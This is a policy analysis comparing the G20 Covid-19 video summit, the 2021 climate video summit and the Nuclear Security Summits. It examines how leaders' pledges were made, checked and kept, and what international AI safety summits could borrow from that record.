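The G20 held an emergency video summit on Covid-19 on 26 March 2020, and Presidents Trump and Xi both took part. In April 2021 President Biden hosted a video summit on climate change with 40 leaders. Leaders announced specific figures at both meetings, which they did not do at the Seoul leaders' session. The G20 leaders announced $5 trillion in economic support, and several of Biden's guests announced percentage cuts in emissions. Governments had settled most of these figures beforehand.

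### The G20 call of 26 March 2020

King Salman of Saudi Arabia chaired the G20 session. *G20 leaders to inject $5 trillion into global economy to fight coronavirus* (Kalin, 2020) reports that the session lasted 90 minutes and followed complaints that the group had reacted slowly. By then the virus had killed more than 21,000 people.

*Selected Steps against a Comprehensive Threat* (Kirton and Warren 2020) counts 47 commitments in the leaders' statement, 20 of them on health. The count is generous, since it includes "We will protect human life." The leaders also promised to share data on the disease, expand the manufacture of medical supplies and give money to vaccine programmes "on a voluntary basis". On trade, they promised to keep medical supplies moving across borders, "consistent with the needs of our citizens". CSIS's *Assessing the G20 Virtual Summit* describes that phrase as code for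 each country doing whatever serves its own interests.

CSIS was disappointed with the statement overall, but notes that the G7 foreign ministers had failed to agree on a joint text the day before, reportedly because the United States wanted to call the disease the "Wuhan virus". The G20 leaders, including China's, did agree on one. Their text does not mention where the virus came from, so officials may simply have left the dispute out.

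### Where the $5 trillion came from

"We are injecting over $5 trillion into the global economy," the leaders wrote in their statement that day (G20, 2020). CSIS found that the figure only added up measures that G20 countries were already taking. China's foreign ministry also described it as the sum of national stimulus packages, according to The News International. The present tense was therefore apt, although Kalin called the injection a pledge in a report for Reuters.

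Governments had already announced essentially all of the money at home, although some of it was not yet law. The largest part was presumably the American package of about $2 trillion. The Senate had passed it late on the night before the call, for reasons unrelated to the G20 summit. The House passed it and Trump signed it the day after the call.

Much of the money was also credit support, such as guarantees on loans to businesses, rather than direct spending. CSIS's *Breaking down the G20 Covid-19 Fiscal Response* (2020) put the G20's total support at $5.3 trillion on 10 April, of which $2.5 trillion was credit support, $2.1 trillion was direct government spending and $0.6 trillion was tax relief. A guarantee costs a government nothing unless the borrower fails to repay, so CSIS counted guarantees at half their value. By 29 April CSIS had raised its estimate to $6.3 trillion. The same measures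 would have come to $5.3 trillion if it had counted guarantees as costing nothing, or $7.4 trillion if it had counted them at full value.

There is still an argument for announcing a total that contains nothing new. When one country borrows to support its economy, some of the money goes on imports and helps its neighbours, so each government would rather that the others spent too. By announcing a joint figure, governments assure one another, and frightened investors, that they are all spending. It is hard to say how much this helped in March 2020, because central banks were intervening on an enormous scale in the same weeks. Leaders who met in person in London in 2009 also announced $5 trillion that consisted largely of existing plans, so the video format was not to blame for the recycled total in 2020.

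The leaders did make one promise about future spending, to "continue to conduct bold and large-scale fiscal support". *2020 G20 Extraordinary Virtual Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Cicci and Popova, 2020) gave members a compliance score of 98% for it. To calculate this score, the G20 Research Group rates how far each member acted on the commitment, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none, and converts the average into a percentage. On fiscal support, 19 members got +1 and Mexico got 0.

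The scoring rules gave a government full marks for any large new programme it adopted between 27 March and 26 May 2020, whatever the reason. With shops and factories closed, almost any government that could borrow would have spent more in those two months. The 98% score is therefore evidence that governments kept the promise, but not that the promise was needed to get them to spend.

Scores were lower where governments had to refrain from something they wanted to do. The promise to avoid unnecessary interference with trade scored 50%, while many countries were restricting exports of medical supplies.

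### What the leaders passed to their ministers

The leaders assigned most of the practical work to ministers. They told health ministers to draw up a set of urgent actions by their April meeting, asked trade ministers to assess the pandemic's effect on trade, and asked finance ministers and central bank governors to write an action plan.

In their statement, the leaders "fully" supported the World Health Organization (WHO) and committed to strengthening its mandate. Trump broke this promise nineteen days later by suspending American payments to the WHO, and Cicci and Popova gave the United States a score of −1 on the commitment. When the health ministers met by video on 19 April, the United States objected to the wording on the WHO, so the ministers issued a short press release instead of the planned communiqué.

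The finance ministers did much better, but they had started earlier. They met by video on 23 March, three days before the leaders, and agreed to develop "a joint G20 Action Plan", according to the G20 (2020) press release. They also discussed how lenders could deal with the debts of poor countries. The leaders then instructed them to do what they had already decided to do. On 31 March the ministers adopted a timetable and gave their working groups until 15 April to deliver, as the G20 (2020) announced. They endorsed the plan on that date "as mandated" by the leaders, in the words of the G20's *Communiqué* (2020).

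### How the debt suspension worked

The most specific result of these meetings was the Debt Service Suspension Initiative, under which governments let poor countries postpone loan payments. The idea came from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a joint statement the day before the leaders' call, they asked governments to suspend payments from the poorest countries immediately (IMF, 2020). They also invited the G20 leaders to assign them to assess each country's needs and prepare a proposal.

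The leaders did neither. They wrote only that they would "continue to address risks of debt vulnerabilities in low-income countries". Kirton and Warren listed the lack of debt relief as one of the summit's shortcomings.

Twenty days later the G20 finance ministers adopted a term sheet, a short list of conditions. It covered every country that could borrow from the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, and every country that the United Nations classed as least developed, 73 in all. To qualify, a country had to be up to date on its payments to the World Bank and the IMF, make a formal request, and either have IMF financing or have asked for it. It also had to spend the money it saved on responding to the crisis, disclose its public debts and limit new borrowing on commercial terms.

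The suspension postponed payments of both interest and principal due from 1 May 2020 to the end of the year. If a country owed the French government $100 million in June 2020, it could pay nothing for a year and then repay the sum over the next three years. The ministers required the new schedule to be neutral in net present value, meaning that the country would pay enough interest for France to lose nothing by waiting.

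Ministers extended the scheme twice, to June 2021 and then to December 2021, as Gulf Today's *G20 extends debt moratorium for poorest nations till end 2021* (2021) reported. Creditors gave countries six years in total, instead of four, to repay the payments they postponed in 2021.

The term sheet was a political promise, not a treaty, but each creditor government carried it out by signing legal agreements with the countries that owed it money. A borrower could then rely on its own agreement even if G20 support faded. Governments have rarely followed AI summit promises with similar legal agreements.

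### What the poor countries got

According to the World Bank's *Debt Service Suspension Initiative* (2022), 48 of the 73 eligible countries took part, and creditors deferred an estimated $12.9 billion between May 2020 and December 2021. When the ministers launched the scheme, the G20 expected governments to suspend $12 billion to $14 billion in 2020 alone and private lenders another $8 billion, according to Debt Justice's *How the G20 debt suspension initiative benefits private lenders* (2021). Governments therefore took twenty months to suspend roughly the amount the G20 had expected them to suspend in eight.

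Some countries chose not to join because they worried that asking for debt relief would damage their credit ratings and disliked having to apply to the IMF, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2020), which monitors the IMF and the World Bank. The World Bank later found limited evidence that joining affected ratings. Other countries had little to gain because they owed little to governments.

Private lenders were the larger problem. The ministers wrote that official creditors "will participate" but could only "call on" private ones to do the same. By Debt Justice's count, private lenders suspended 0.2% of the payments due to them from the 46 countries that had applied by mid-2021, while governments suspended 48%. Debt Justice campaigns for debt cancellation and wants governments to compel lenders, but its count is consistent with the World Bank's report that only one private creditor joined.

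This meant that a country's relief depended on who its creditors were. Liberia avoided 78% of its payments, while Grenada avoided 1% because it owed most of its money to private lenders and international banks. A country could also use what it saved on a Chinese loan to pay a London bank. China had reason to resent this, since it deferred more than any other creditor, $5.7 billion by June 2021.

The World Bank asked other lenders to suspend debt payments but did not suspend payments on its own loans. Suspending them might have harmed the Bank's credit rating and made its future loans more expensive. It lent more instead, and paid out $31.1 billion to eligible countries between April 2020 and June 2021. For most of them, this was probably worth more than a suspension would have been.

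The World Bank and the IMF also checked how countries used the money. Countries that joined in 2020 received relief equal to 0.5% of their national income on average and spent 1.6% on responding to the pandemic. This is consistent with the borrowers' promise, though they might have spent as much without the relief.

Compliance scores are a poor guide to how much of the debt payments members suspended. In November 2020 the G20 leaders, again meeting by video, committed to carrying out the suspension. The G20 Research Group's *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021) scored members' compliance at +0.65, or about 83%. China got full marks and Saudi Arabia got half. Yet by Debt Justice's figures, Saudi Arabia had suspended 71% of the payments due to it, and China 45%. The two measures cover different months, but that is unlikely to explain the reversed order.

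### Did the leaders' call bring about the suspension?

Judging by the dates, it would probably have happened anyway. Officials at the World Bank and the IMF proposed it, finance ministers had the subject on their agenda before the leaders met, and the two institutions already planned to seek governments' approval at their spring meetings on 16 and 17 April. On the day it was made, the heads of both institutions welcomed the G20's decision "to respond to our call" (IMF's *Joint Statement by World Bank Group President David Malpass* (2020)), referring to the call they had issued on 25 March.

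The leaders' session might have mattered in China's case. China was the largest government lender to poor countries but did not belong to the Paris Club, the group of mostly Western creditor governments that usually negotiates debt relief together. The Bretton Woods Project reported in April 2020 that the deal followed China's commitment to act in line with the club. A Chinese finance minister would find it easier to agree to this after Xi had joined a call that mentioned poor countries' debts, but there is no direct evidence that Xi's participation led to the commitment.

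The finance ministers also met by video on 15 April, with the same twenty members as the leaders' call, and agreed on start dates, eligibility rules and a repayment schedule. This is evidence against blaming video for vague texts. The ministers controlled the loans in question, and their working groups had spent two weeks on the details.

### The climate summit of April 2021

Biden promised during his campaign to host a climate summit within 100 days of taking office. He held it on 22 and 23 April 2021, starting on his ninety-third day as president. The White House's *Leaders Summit on Climate Summary of Proceedings* (2021) called it the largest virtual gathering of world leaders. The Nation's *Biden spells out U.S. climate goal* (2021) described presidents and prime ministers setting out their plans one after another on a large screen while Biden sat at a horseshoe-shaped table in the White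 House. The leaders did not negotiate a joint text at the summit.

Video helped with attendance. Xi took part, though he made no foreign trips between January 2020 and September 2022. President Putin of Russia also spoke, a week after Biden imposed new sanctions on his country.

Axios' *All the new emissions targets announced at Biden’s climate summit* (2021) describes the aim as more ambitious cuts through non-binding commitments. Three large economies announced new national targets for 2030:

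| Country | Earlier target | New target for 2030 | Formal filing | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 50–52% below 2005 | April 2021 | About 20% below 2005 in 2024; left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 |
| Japan | 26% below 2013 by 2030 | 46% below 2013, with efforts towards 50% | October 2021 | About 27% below 2013 in the year to March 2024 |
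| Canada | 30% below 2005 by 2030 | 40–45% below 2005 | July 2021 | About 8.5% below 2005 in 2023 |

The percentages for different countries are not directly comparable. Japan measures from 2013, when its emissions were unusually high because it had shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident. A percentage cut from that peak is easier than the same percentage cut from a normal year.

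The White House said countries with half the world's economy had now committed to the cuts needed to keep warming within reach of 1.5°C. The United States, Japan and Canada together produced only about a third of world output, so reaching half meant counting economies such as the EU and Britain, which had already set their targets. The G7 Research Group found that only three of the 20 biggest emitters had raised their overall targets, while two more had strengthened their plans on coal.

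### The weeks before the summit

In the weeks before the summit, John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, travelled to countries whose leaders would attend by video. By mid-April he had visited India, Britain, Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates and had landed in Shanghai, with Seoul still to come, according to The Japan Times (2021). The newspaper wrote that the summit was "shaping up to be a disappointment" if judged by new goals. The Shanghai visit led to a joint statement by the United States and China on climate cooperation, which Oxford Analytica's *Climate talks highlight shortcomings in global efforts* called a major shift, at least in tone.

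Japan and Canada were easier to persuade. A week before the summit, Canada was already planning to present a stronger target that month, and Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, was discussing one, according to Financial Advisor's *Biden's Global Climate Debut Risks Falling Short on New Goals*. In a video call in February, Biden and Prime Minister Trudeau had agreed to raise their countries' ambitions. Suga and Biden launched a climate partnership at the White House on 16 April. Suga announced the 46% target at a government meeting in Tokyo on 22 April, hours before he repeated it to the other leaders.

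Diplomacy alone did not produce new targets, though. Kerry visited India and China, but neither government raised its national target at the summit. The two countries that raised theirs alongside the United States were close allies that wanted good relations with a new president. Both had already promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050 and needed a stronger 2030 target to make that promise credible.

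### From a speech to a treaty filing

Governments file climate plans, called nationally determined contributions, under the Paris Agreement. In each plan, a government states how far it will cut its emissions and by when. The United Nations climate secretariat records the plans in a public register. A government may strengthen its current plan at any time.

A leader who announces a climate target at a summit can also file it formally. The United States filed its new target on 21 April, the day before Biden announced it to the other leaders, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network. Canada filed its target in July and Japan in October.

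A government that files a target must maintain the contribution, take domestic measures towards it and report on progress every two years, but it does not have to reach the target. Experts from other countries review the reports. Canada went further and wrote its filed target for 2030 into domestic law in June 2021. The law requires ministers to publish plans and progress reports but has no penalty for missing the target.

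Filing also helped targets survive changes of leader. Suga resigned before Japan had filed its 46% target, and the government of his successor, Fumio Kishida, submitted it less than three weeks after taking office. Japan kept the 46% target when it filed targets for 2035 and 2040 in February 2025, under another prime minister. The Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds had no similar filing to protect it.

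### Where the three targets stand

The American target has lapsed. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Congress passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 but cut many of them back in 2025. Emissions in 2024 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, so meeting the target would have required cutting them by another 30 percentage points in six years, which would have been hard even under a president who supported it.

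Of the three, only Japan was clearly on course at the latest of these counts. It had cut emissions by about 27% in ten years and needed to cut another 19 percentage points in the next seven, almost exactly the same pace. Some of the earlier reduction came from restarting nuclear plants and from a shrinking industrial base, and Japan can't count on repeating either.

Canada formally kept its target. To meet it, the country would have to cut emissions between 2023 and 2030 at more than nine times its average rate since 2005, which nobody seriously expects. In 2025, the government also abolished the carbon charge on consumers' fuel, one of its main climate policies.

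### What the two video summits caused

| Test | G20 leaders, March 2020 | G20 finance ministers, April 2020 | Three climate targets, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political commitment | Political commitment, carried out through binding loan agreements | Political commitment, then a treaty filing with no duty to reach the target |
| Precision | $5 trillion in existing measures; otherwise mostly broad aims | Eligible countries, dates and repayment terms | A percentage, a base year and a deadline of 2030 |
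| Checking | Ministers to report on their action plan | World Bank and IMF monitored spending and published sums | Reports every two years and expert review |
| Delivery | Spending rose; the United States stopped paying the WHO | 48 countries deferred $12.9 billion; one private lender joined | Japan on pace in early 2024, Canada far behind, the United States out |

The G20 call mostly presented decisions made elsewhere. It publicised the national stimulus packages and confirmed an instruction that the finance ministers had in effect given themselves. It may have reassured investors and made it easier for China to cooperate on debt, but neither effect is established.

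The climate summit had more influence because it gave governments a date for announcing new targets. The United States needed a new target after rejoining the Paris Agreement, and Biden could not ask others for stronger targets without one of his own. Other governments were due to bring new targets to the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow that November. Japan and Canada would probably have announced theirs later that year anyway, but the summit brought the announcements forward by up to six months.

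The summit may also have led countries to announce higher targets. Canada's budget, published three days before the summit, projected that existing and new policies would cut emissions by about 36% by 2030, and Trudeau then announced a target of 40–45%. His government expected to appear beside a president who had just promised 50%, which gave it a reason to go higher. If so, Canada's record since then suggests that the higher target achieved little.

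Almost none of this depended on the leaders talking to each other on the day. They read out numbers they had already settled, as leaders also do at in-person summits. An in-person meeting on the same date would have set the same deadline, though Xi would not have come and the pandemic would have kept many others at home.

### What AI lacks, and what it shares

Emissions have an agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and governments count them by common rules. AI safety has no such unit, and governments still can't agree on a threshold for severe risk. They could count something simpler, such as safety tests. Each government could promise to have independent testers examine every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, before anyone sells it in that country. An outsider could check the promise by comparing a list of models on sale with a list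 of tests. The count would measure effort rather than safety, and companies might train models to stay just below the line. Still, the leaders in Seoul could have made such a promise without waiting for scientists to settle what counts as a dangerous model.

AI also lacks a treaty under which governments could file their promises. The Council of Europe's convention is the nearest equivalent, but it is not yet in force, it largely leaves out testing before release, and China has not signed it. The Paris Agreement was already in force and included nearly every country when Biden invited leaders to his climate summit, but it did not prevent the United States from withdrawing.

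The third difference is who has to act. Finance ministers could suspend debt payments because governments had made the loans. Governments pay for AI safety institutes, which is one reason the network of institutes exists, but companies build the models. That makes AI closer to the part of the debt initiative that failed. Private lenders kept collecting because each would have lost money by stopping while its rivals were paid. AI companies give much the same reason for weakening their promises to pause.

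Debt Justice proposed changing the law in Britain and New York, because British or New York law governs nearly all of the poor countries' private loans. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with most of the leading developers based in the United States, so a few legislatures could impose duties on them that forty leaders on a video call could only request.

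## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

Leaders met in person at four Nuclear Security Summits to discuss how to keep the material for nuclear weapons away from terrorists, a technical problem they could measure in kilograms. In Prague in April 2009, President Obama had called for the first summit and set a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The summits took place in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The first drew 47 countries, 38 of them represented by a head of state or government, and the later ones drew 52 or 53.

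A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), meaning uranium with at least 20% of the isotope that splits most easily. Terrorists can't produce either, but they might steal some and build a crude bomb. Civilian research centres in dozens of countries held HEU as reactor fuel, often with poor security. Governments could guard this fuel better, or convert the reactors to low-enriched uranium, which can't be used to make a bomb, and ship the HEU away.

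### National pledges and group pledges

Each summit produced a communiqué that every government had to accept, and these texts were cautious. According to *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016), American officials wanted leaders at the 2016 summit to accept that they could not delegate responsibility for nuclear security. After negotiations, the communiqué's only sentence on this point was "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

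The more useful promises were made outside the communiqués. Before the first summit, the Americans encouraged each government to bring its own specific pledge, such as converting a reactor, ratifying a treaty or opening a training centre. Diplomats called these pledges "house gifts". From 2012, groups of willing countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and the security of radioactive sources, without needing other countries to agree. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, which draws on interviews with diplomats, reports that many participants considered these group pledges more substantive than the communiqués.

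A joint pledge from 2014 came close to creating binding rules. Thirty-five countries promised to write guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear watchdog, into their national regulations and to invite foreign experts to review their security. Jordan, India and China joined later. The guidance remained voluntary internationally, but nuclear operators would have to follow it once their governments made it law.

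Sherpas did the work between summits. They met three times before the first one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, while their deputies met separately to work on the details. The sherpas planned to meet again that December to review progress. At each later summit, governments reported on what they had done about earlier pledges. Gary Samore, who managed the process for Obama, told Tobey that the summits were mainly valuable as an "action forcing event", because leaders wanted achievements to show. Many reactor conversions and shipments were already planned but were waiting for a ministry's approval, and a leader who was about to see Obama had a reason to ask about the delay.

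### Ukraine's uranium, from pledge to removal

Ukraine held highly enriched uranium (HEU) at several research sites. The institute in Kharkiv alone may have had 75 kilograms enriched to 90%, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). Ukraine's security council approved removing all of the country's HEU on 6 April 2010, six days before the Washington summit. President Viktor Yanukovych announced the decision in Washington and agreed to complete the removal by the next summit.

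In return, Obama promised money and technical help so that Ukraine's research facilities could use low-enriched fuel. The two countries' foreign ministers later signed an agreement on carrying out the exchange, as World Nuclear News' *US, Ukraine follow up on security pledge* reported.

The first shipment went to Russia for disposal in May 2010. In December another 50 kilograms of unused fuel left three sites, according to the NNSA, the American agency that helped organise the removals. The last trainload, spent fuel from a reactor in Kyiv, crossed the Russian border on 25 March 2012, according to the panel's *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012). The Seoul summit opened the next day. The White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* gives the total as 234 kilograms, removed in six operations.

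Ukraine had other reasons to agree. It wanted the equipment, and Yanukovych, elected two months earlier, wanted good relations with Washington. But the council decided just before one summit and the last shipment left just before the next, which is strong evidence that the deadlines mattered.

The result also outlasted the government that promised it. Yanukovych fled Ukraine in February 2014, and within weeks Russia seized Crimea, where press reports had placed some of the HEU. The uranium was already gone, so no later Ukrainian leader had to be persuaded to keep the pledge.

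### Pledges kept and countries cleared

Estimates of how many pledges governments made vary widely. In *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016), the White House counts more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits, over three-quarters of them fulfilled, and nearly 90 more in 2016. Tobey counts about 12 pledges in 2016 and warns that new pledges are hard to distinguish from work already under way. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, put the total for all four summits at more than 935, apparently because they counted many separate actions, including individual workshops.

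The figure for the share of pledges fulfilled is a little more reliable. The Arms Control Association (2012), an American non-profit, estimated from public sources that governments had completed about 80% of the 2010 pledges by February 2012. The White House's figure is similar, but many of the public sources were the governments' own statements.

Removals of material are easier to count. The White House reports that governments removed or diluted HEU and plutonium from more than 50 sites in 30 countries, enough material for over 150 weapons. Japan alone gave up more than 500 kilograms by 2016, as it had promised two years earlier. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of all their HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. Other counts range from 13 to 18 countries, partly because they cover different dates.

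The summits did not cause all of this. Five of the 14 countries (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never attended one. The United States had been helping other countries remove HEU for years, and by the end of 2008 it had taken back, or sent to Russia, nearly two tonnes. Governments removed more than three tonnes during the summit years. However, according to Tobey, the number of reactors converted to safer fuel fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine in the next five. Some of the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert, and others closed instead. The summits probably brought forward many removals, but they built on a programme that already had money, staff and a list of sites.

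### More ratifications for a stalled treaty

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1979 and at first mainly covered civilian material in transit between countries. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to civilian material in storage and use, and to nuclear facilities. Two-thirds of the members had to ratify the amendment, and by 2009 only about 20 had. More than 80 others did so over the next seven years, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

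Two comparisons support the view that the summits helped. The yearly rate of ratification roughly doubled once they were planned, and by mid-2018, 47 of the 53 participating states had joined the amendment, compared with about two-thirds of the convention's other members. But summit participants were also more likely to have nuclear facilities and therefore a reason to ratify, and most of the 116 states that had joined by then had never attended a summit.

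The United States itself ratified only in 2015. The Senate had approved ratification in 2008, before Obama took office, but Congress took seven more years to pass the necessary legislation. Obama had started the summits and hosted the first one, but he could not get the United States to ratify on time.

The amended convention is binding, but it sets no standard for the national nuclear security rules it requires governments to have. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch sherpa, points out in an essay published by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that the convention has no verification measures, and that only a small share of members had met an older duty to tell the IAEA about their laws.

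### Objections to the summits' record

Governments mostly reported on themselves. Before the 2012 summit they rejected a common reporting form, so each chose what to include. Kutchesfahani and colleagues recorded which group pledges each country had joined, but not whether it had carried them out. One defence of self-reporting is that progress on the most important pledges was hard to fake. If Ukraine claimed to have shipped 50 kilograms of uranium to Russia, for example, Russia could weigh what arrived. But many pledges were to improve training or "strengthen" regulations, which other countries couldn't check in this way.

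Another objection is that leaders pledged things that were easy or already done. The Arms Control Association (2011) listed Chile's removal of all its HEU as a completed pledge from the 2010 summit, but the last of it had left Chile the month before. Tobey acknowledges that governments have already taken many of the easy actions. Even an easy removal reduces the danger, though, because the material can no longer be stolen from the country that held it.

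The most serious gap was military material, which made up about 83% of the world's HEU and plutonium. The amended convention does not cover it, and governments with nuclear weapons refused to open their stocks to inspection. The first communiqué recognised a duty to secure material in weapons, and Tobey argues that military officials have learned from civilian guidance, but outsiders cannot check whether they have. The three tonnes removed during the summit years were less than 0.2% of the world total. That share understates their importance, because a poorly guarded university reactor is an easier target for thieves than a missile base.

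Russia, which has more of this material than any other country, stayed away in 2016. Its foreign ministry accused the organisers of suppressing dissent and interfering in the IAEA's work, and relations with Washington had collapsed over Ukraine. Russia still took part in a separate initiative against nuclear terrorism, which it chaired jointly with the United States. CSIS argues that Obama's popularity at first made foreign leaders eager to bring pledges, but also tied a technical subject to one president and his quarrels. Leaders' involvement can speed up technical cooperation, but it also makes that cooperation more vulnerable when relations between countries worsen.

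The work slowed after the leaders stopped meeting, though some of them had lost interest before that. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, had prepared four summits for four different Belgian leaders and complained of "summit fatigue". In 2016 the participants adopted action plans for five international bodies and set up a contact group of senior officials to meet at least once a year. But IAEA ministers adopted a weak statement that December, partly because countries that had not been invited to the summits rejected their conclusions. Laura Holgate, Obama's sherpa for the later summits, wrote in 2018 that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten" their leaders' pledges. She also noted that many of the achievements, which included the shipments, were permanent, though the training programmes were not.

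| Test | Communiqués | Ukraine's pledge, 2010 | Group pledge on IAEA guidance, 2014 | Amended convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political commitment | Political commitment, followed by an agreement with the United States | Political commitment to change national rules | Treaty, in force since May 2016 |
| Precision | Broad aims with many caveats | All HEU, by the 2012 summit | Named guidance and expert reviews; no common deadline | General principles, no specific standard |
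| Checking | Governments' own reports | Russia, the United States and the IAEA took part in the removal | Voluntary expert reviews | Members report their laws; a conference reviews the treaty |
| Delivery | Hard to judge | 234 kilograms removed by the deadline | 38 countries joined; no full record of compliance | 116 states had joined by mid-2018 |

### What AI summits could borrow

Few people, if any, seem to have proposed these summits as a model for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from early weapons research to international institutions and safety regulation. Proposals that draw on nuclear history often start from the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) does. Velasco and colleagues compared the AI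 summits with the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences, but not with the Nuclear Security Summits, although the meetings they want between AI summits would do some of what the nuclear sherpas did.

The easiest feature of the nuclear summits to copy is the national pledge with a report due at the next summit. At Seoul in 2024, leaders mostly described what their governments had already done. The hosts could instead have asked each leader to bring one new measure, such as funding for a testing team or a law giving the country's safety institute access to models before release, and put a progress report on the agenda in Paris. Ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention would be a good pledge, because the nuclear summits' record suggests that leaders can help most when a treaty already exists and parliaments have yet to ratify it.

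Group pledges would let some governments go further than the United States or China will accept. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), the New Delhi summit was too crowded for much concrete progress in its main sessions. A group pledge avoids that problem without excluding anyone from the summit. The nine governments that signed the Paris declaration in November 2026 made something like a group pledge, but set no date for reporting back.

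Neither feature requires a material that can be weighed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* notes that the Global Health Security Agenda, an effort to prepare countries for epidemics, adopted the same method of voluntary group pledges. This shows that governments find the method convenient, but not that it works as well for epidemics.

Shipping uranium out of a country has no real equivalent in AI. Hatz notes the objection that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. A government can confirm that a reactor no longer holds HEU, but a company that deletes a dangerous model may have a copy elsewhere, and so may anyone who has stolen it. The advanced chips used to train models are physical and easier to count. But Ukraine got replacement fuel when it gave up its HEU, whereas a country that gives up chips loses computing power it wants for many other purposes.

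The incentives differ too. Tobey says national pledges succeeded partly because a country that secures its own nuclear material becomes safer even if no other country acts. He contrasts this with arms control, trade and carbon emissions, where acting alone can put a country at a disadvantage. A government that makes its AI companies delay a risky model has the same problem. Protecting model weights from theft is closer to the nuclear case because it benefits both the country and the company. It would suit a national pledge well, and it is also the area where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence that companies had kept their promises to the White House.

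The nuclear summits could reduce the danger of theft without covering the largest stocks, because much of that danger came from small, poorly guarded sites in many countries. AI safety commitments depend more on the United States and China, where a few companies make most frontier models. If fifty other governments kept their pledges on testing, those companies could still train and use the most dangerous models at home.

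## How far governments keep summit promises, and what video changes

The estimate that governments kept about four-fifths of their first nuclear security pledges rests largely on their own statements. The G7 and the G20 have a longer and more independent record. The G7 Research Group in Toronto, a network of scholars and students, has rated members' actions after each year's summit since 1996, and its sister group has done the same for the G20 since 2008. Nobody has kept a comparable record for video summits. The evidence on video comes from psychology, research on diplomacy, and the meetings that moved online in 2020 and 2021.

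### How the compliance score works

Both groups follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Analysts read the summit's texts and pick out the commitments, meaning joint promises of future action that are precise enough to measure. They count "we pledge" as a commitment but not "we welcome". A summit can easily produce more than a hundred commitments, so they choose a sample. They then rate each member +1, 0 or −1, as they did for the G20's pandemic promises.

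Suppose the eight members of the G7 (seven countries and the EU) promise to set up teams to test AI models. A year later, five have working teams, two are still hiring and one has done nothing. Analysts score these outcomes 1, 0 and −1 respectively, so the total is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4 and the average is 0.5 per member. To get a percentage, they add 1 to the average, divide by 2 and multiply by 100, which gives 75%.

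Only five of the eight members, or 62.5%, kept the promise in full, although the score was 75%. Members still hiring get half credit, so if all eight were still hiring, they would score 50%, the same as if four had finished and four had done nothing.

Rapson and Kirton use a stricter count in *AI for Global Governance*, reporting that members had fully met only 62% of G7 commitments and 54% of G20 commitments. The average scores are higher, at 78% for the G7 and 72% for the G20. The G20 Research Group calculated the G20 average in 2020.

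Together these figures roughly show how governments fall short. An average of 78% is +0.56 on the original scale. If 62% of the ratings are +1, about 6% must be −1 and 32% must be 0. The same calculation for the G20 gives about 10% failures and 36% partial results. The averages and the counts cover slightly different years, so these shares are approximate. Still, of the promises that analysts check, governments seem to ignore few and leave many more half done.

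### What counts as keeping a promise

Analysts choose the sample mainly to include important promises that cover the summit's themes, but they may also prefer promises that members could keep within a year and that they can judge from public information. This probably raises the scores a little, because slow or secret work tends to be left out.

The rules on evidence are mostly generous. A minister's speech repeating the promise counts as compliance, though of the weakest kind. Analysts don't have to show that the summit caused an action, so a government can score for something it would have done anyway, or even for something it did earlier. If G7 leaders promised next year to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, the EU, which ratified it in May 2026, would get +1 simply for not withdrawing. But a member gets −1 if the analysts search everywhere and find nothing.

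Under these rules, a vague promise can easily earn full marks. At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, G20 leaders promised to promote international cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all twenty members +1, a score of 100%. The evidence for Argentina included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus. The analysts applied their rules correctly, because the governments had held the kind of discussions they promised.

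### Three figures for the G7 on AI

Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that G7 members complied with their AI commitments at an average of 92%, well above the 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. The 92% comes from four commitments:

| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
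| Biarritz, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an "open and human centric approach" to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Tell ministers to start the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |

None of these four commitments required a government to test a model or restrict a company. The sample is also tiny, and another four commitments at 64% would bring the average down to 78%. There is therefore no good reason to think governments keep AI promises unusually well.

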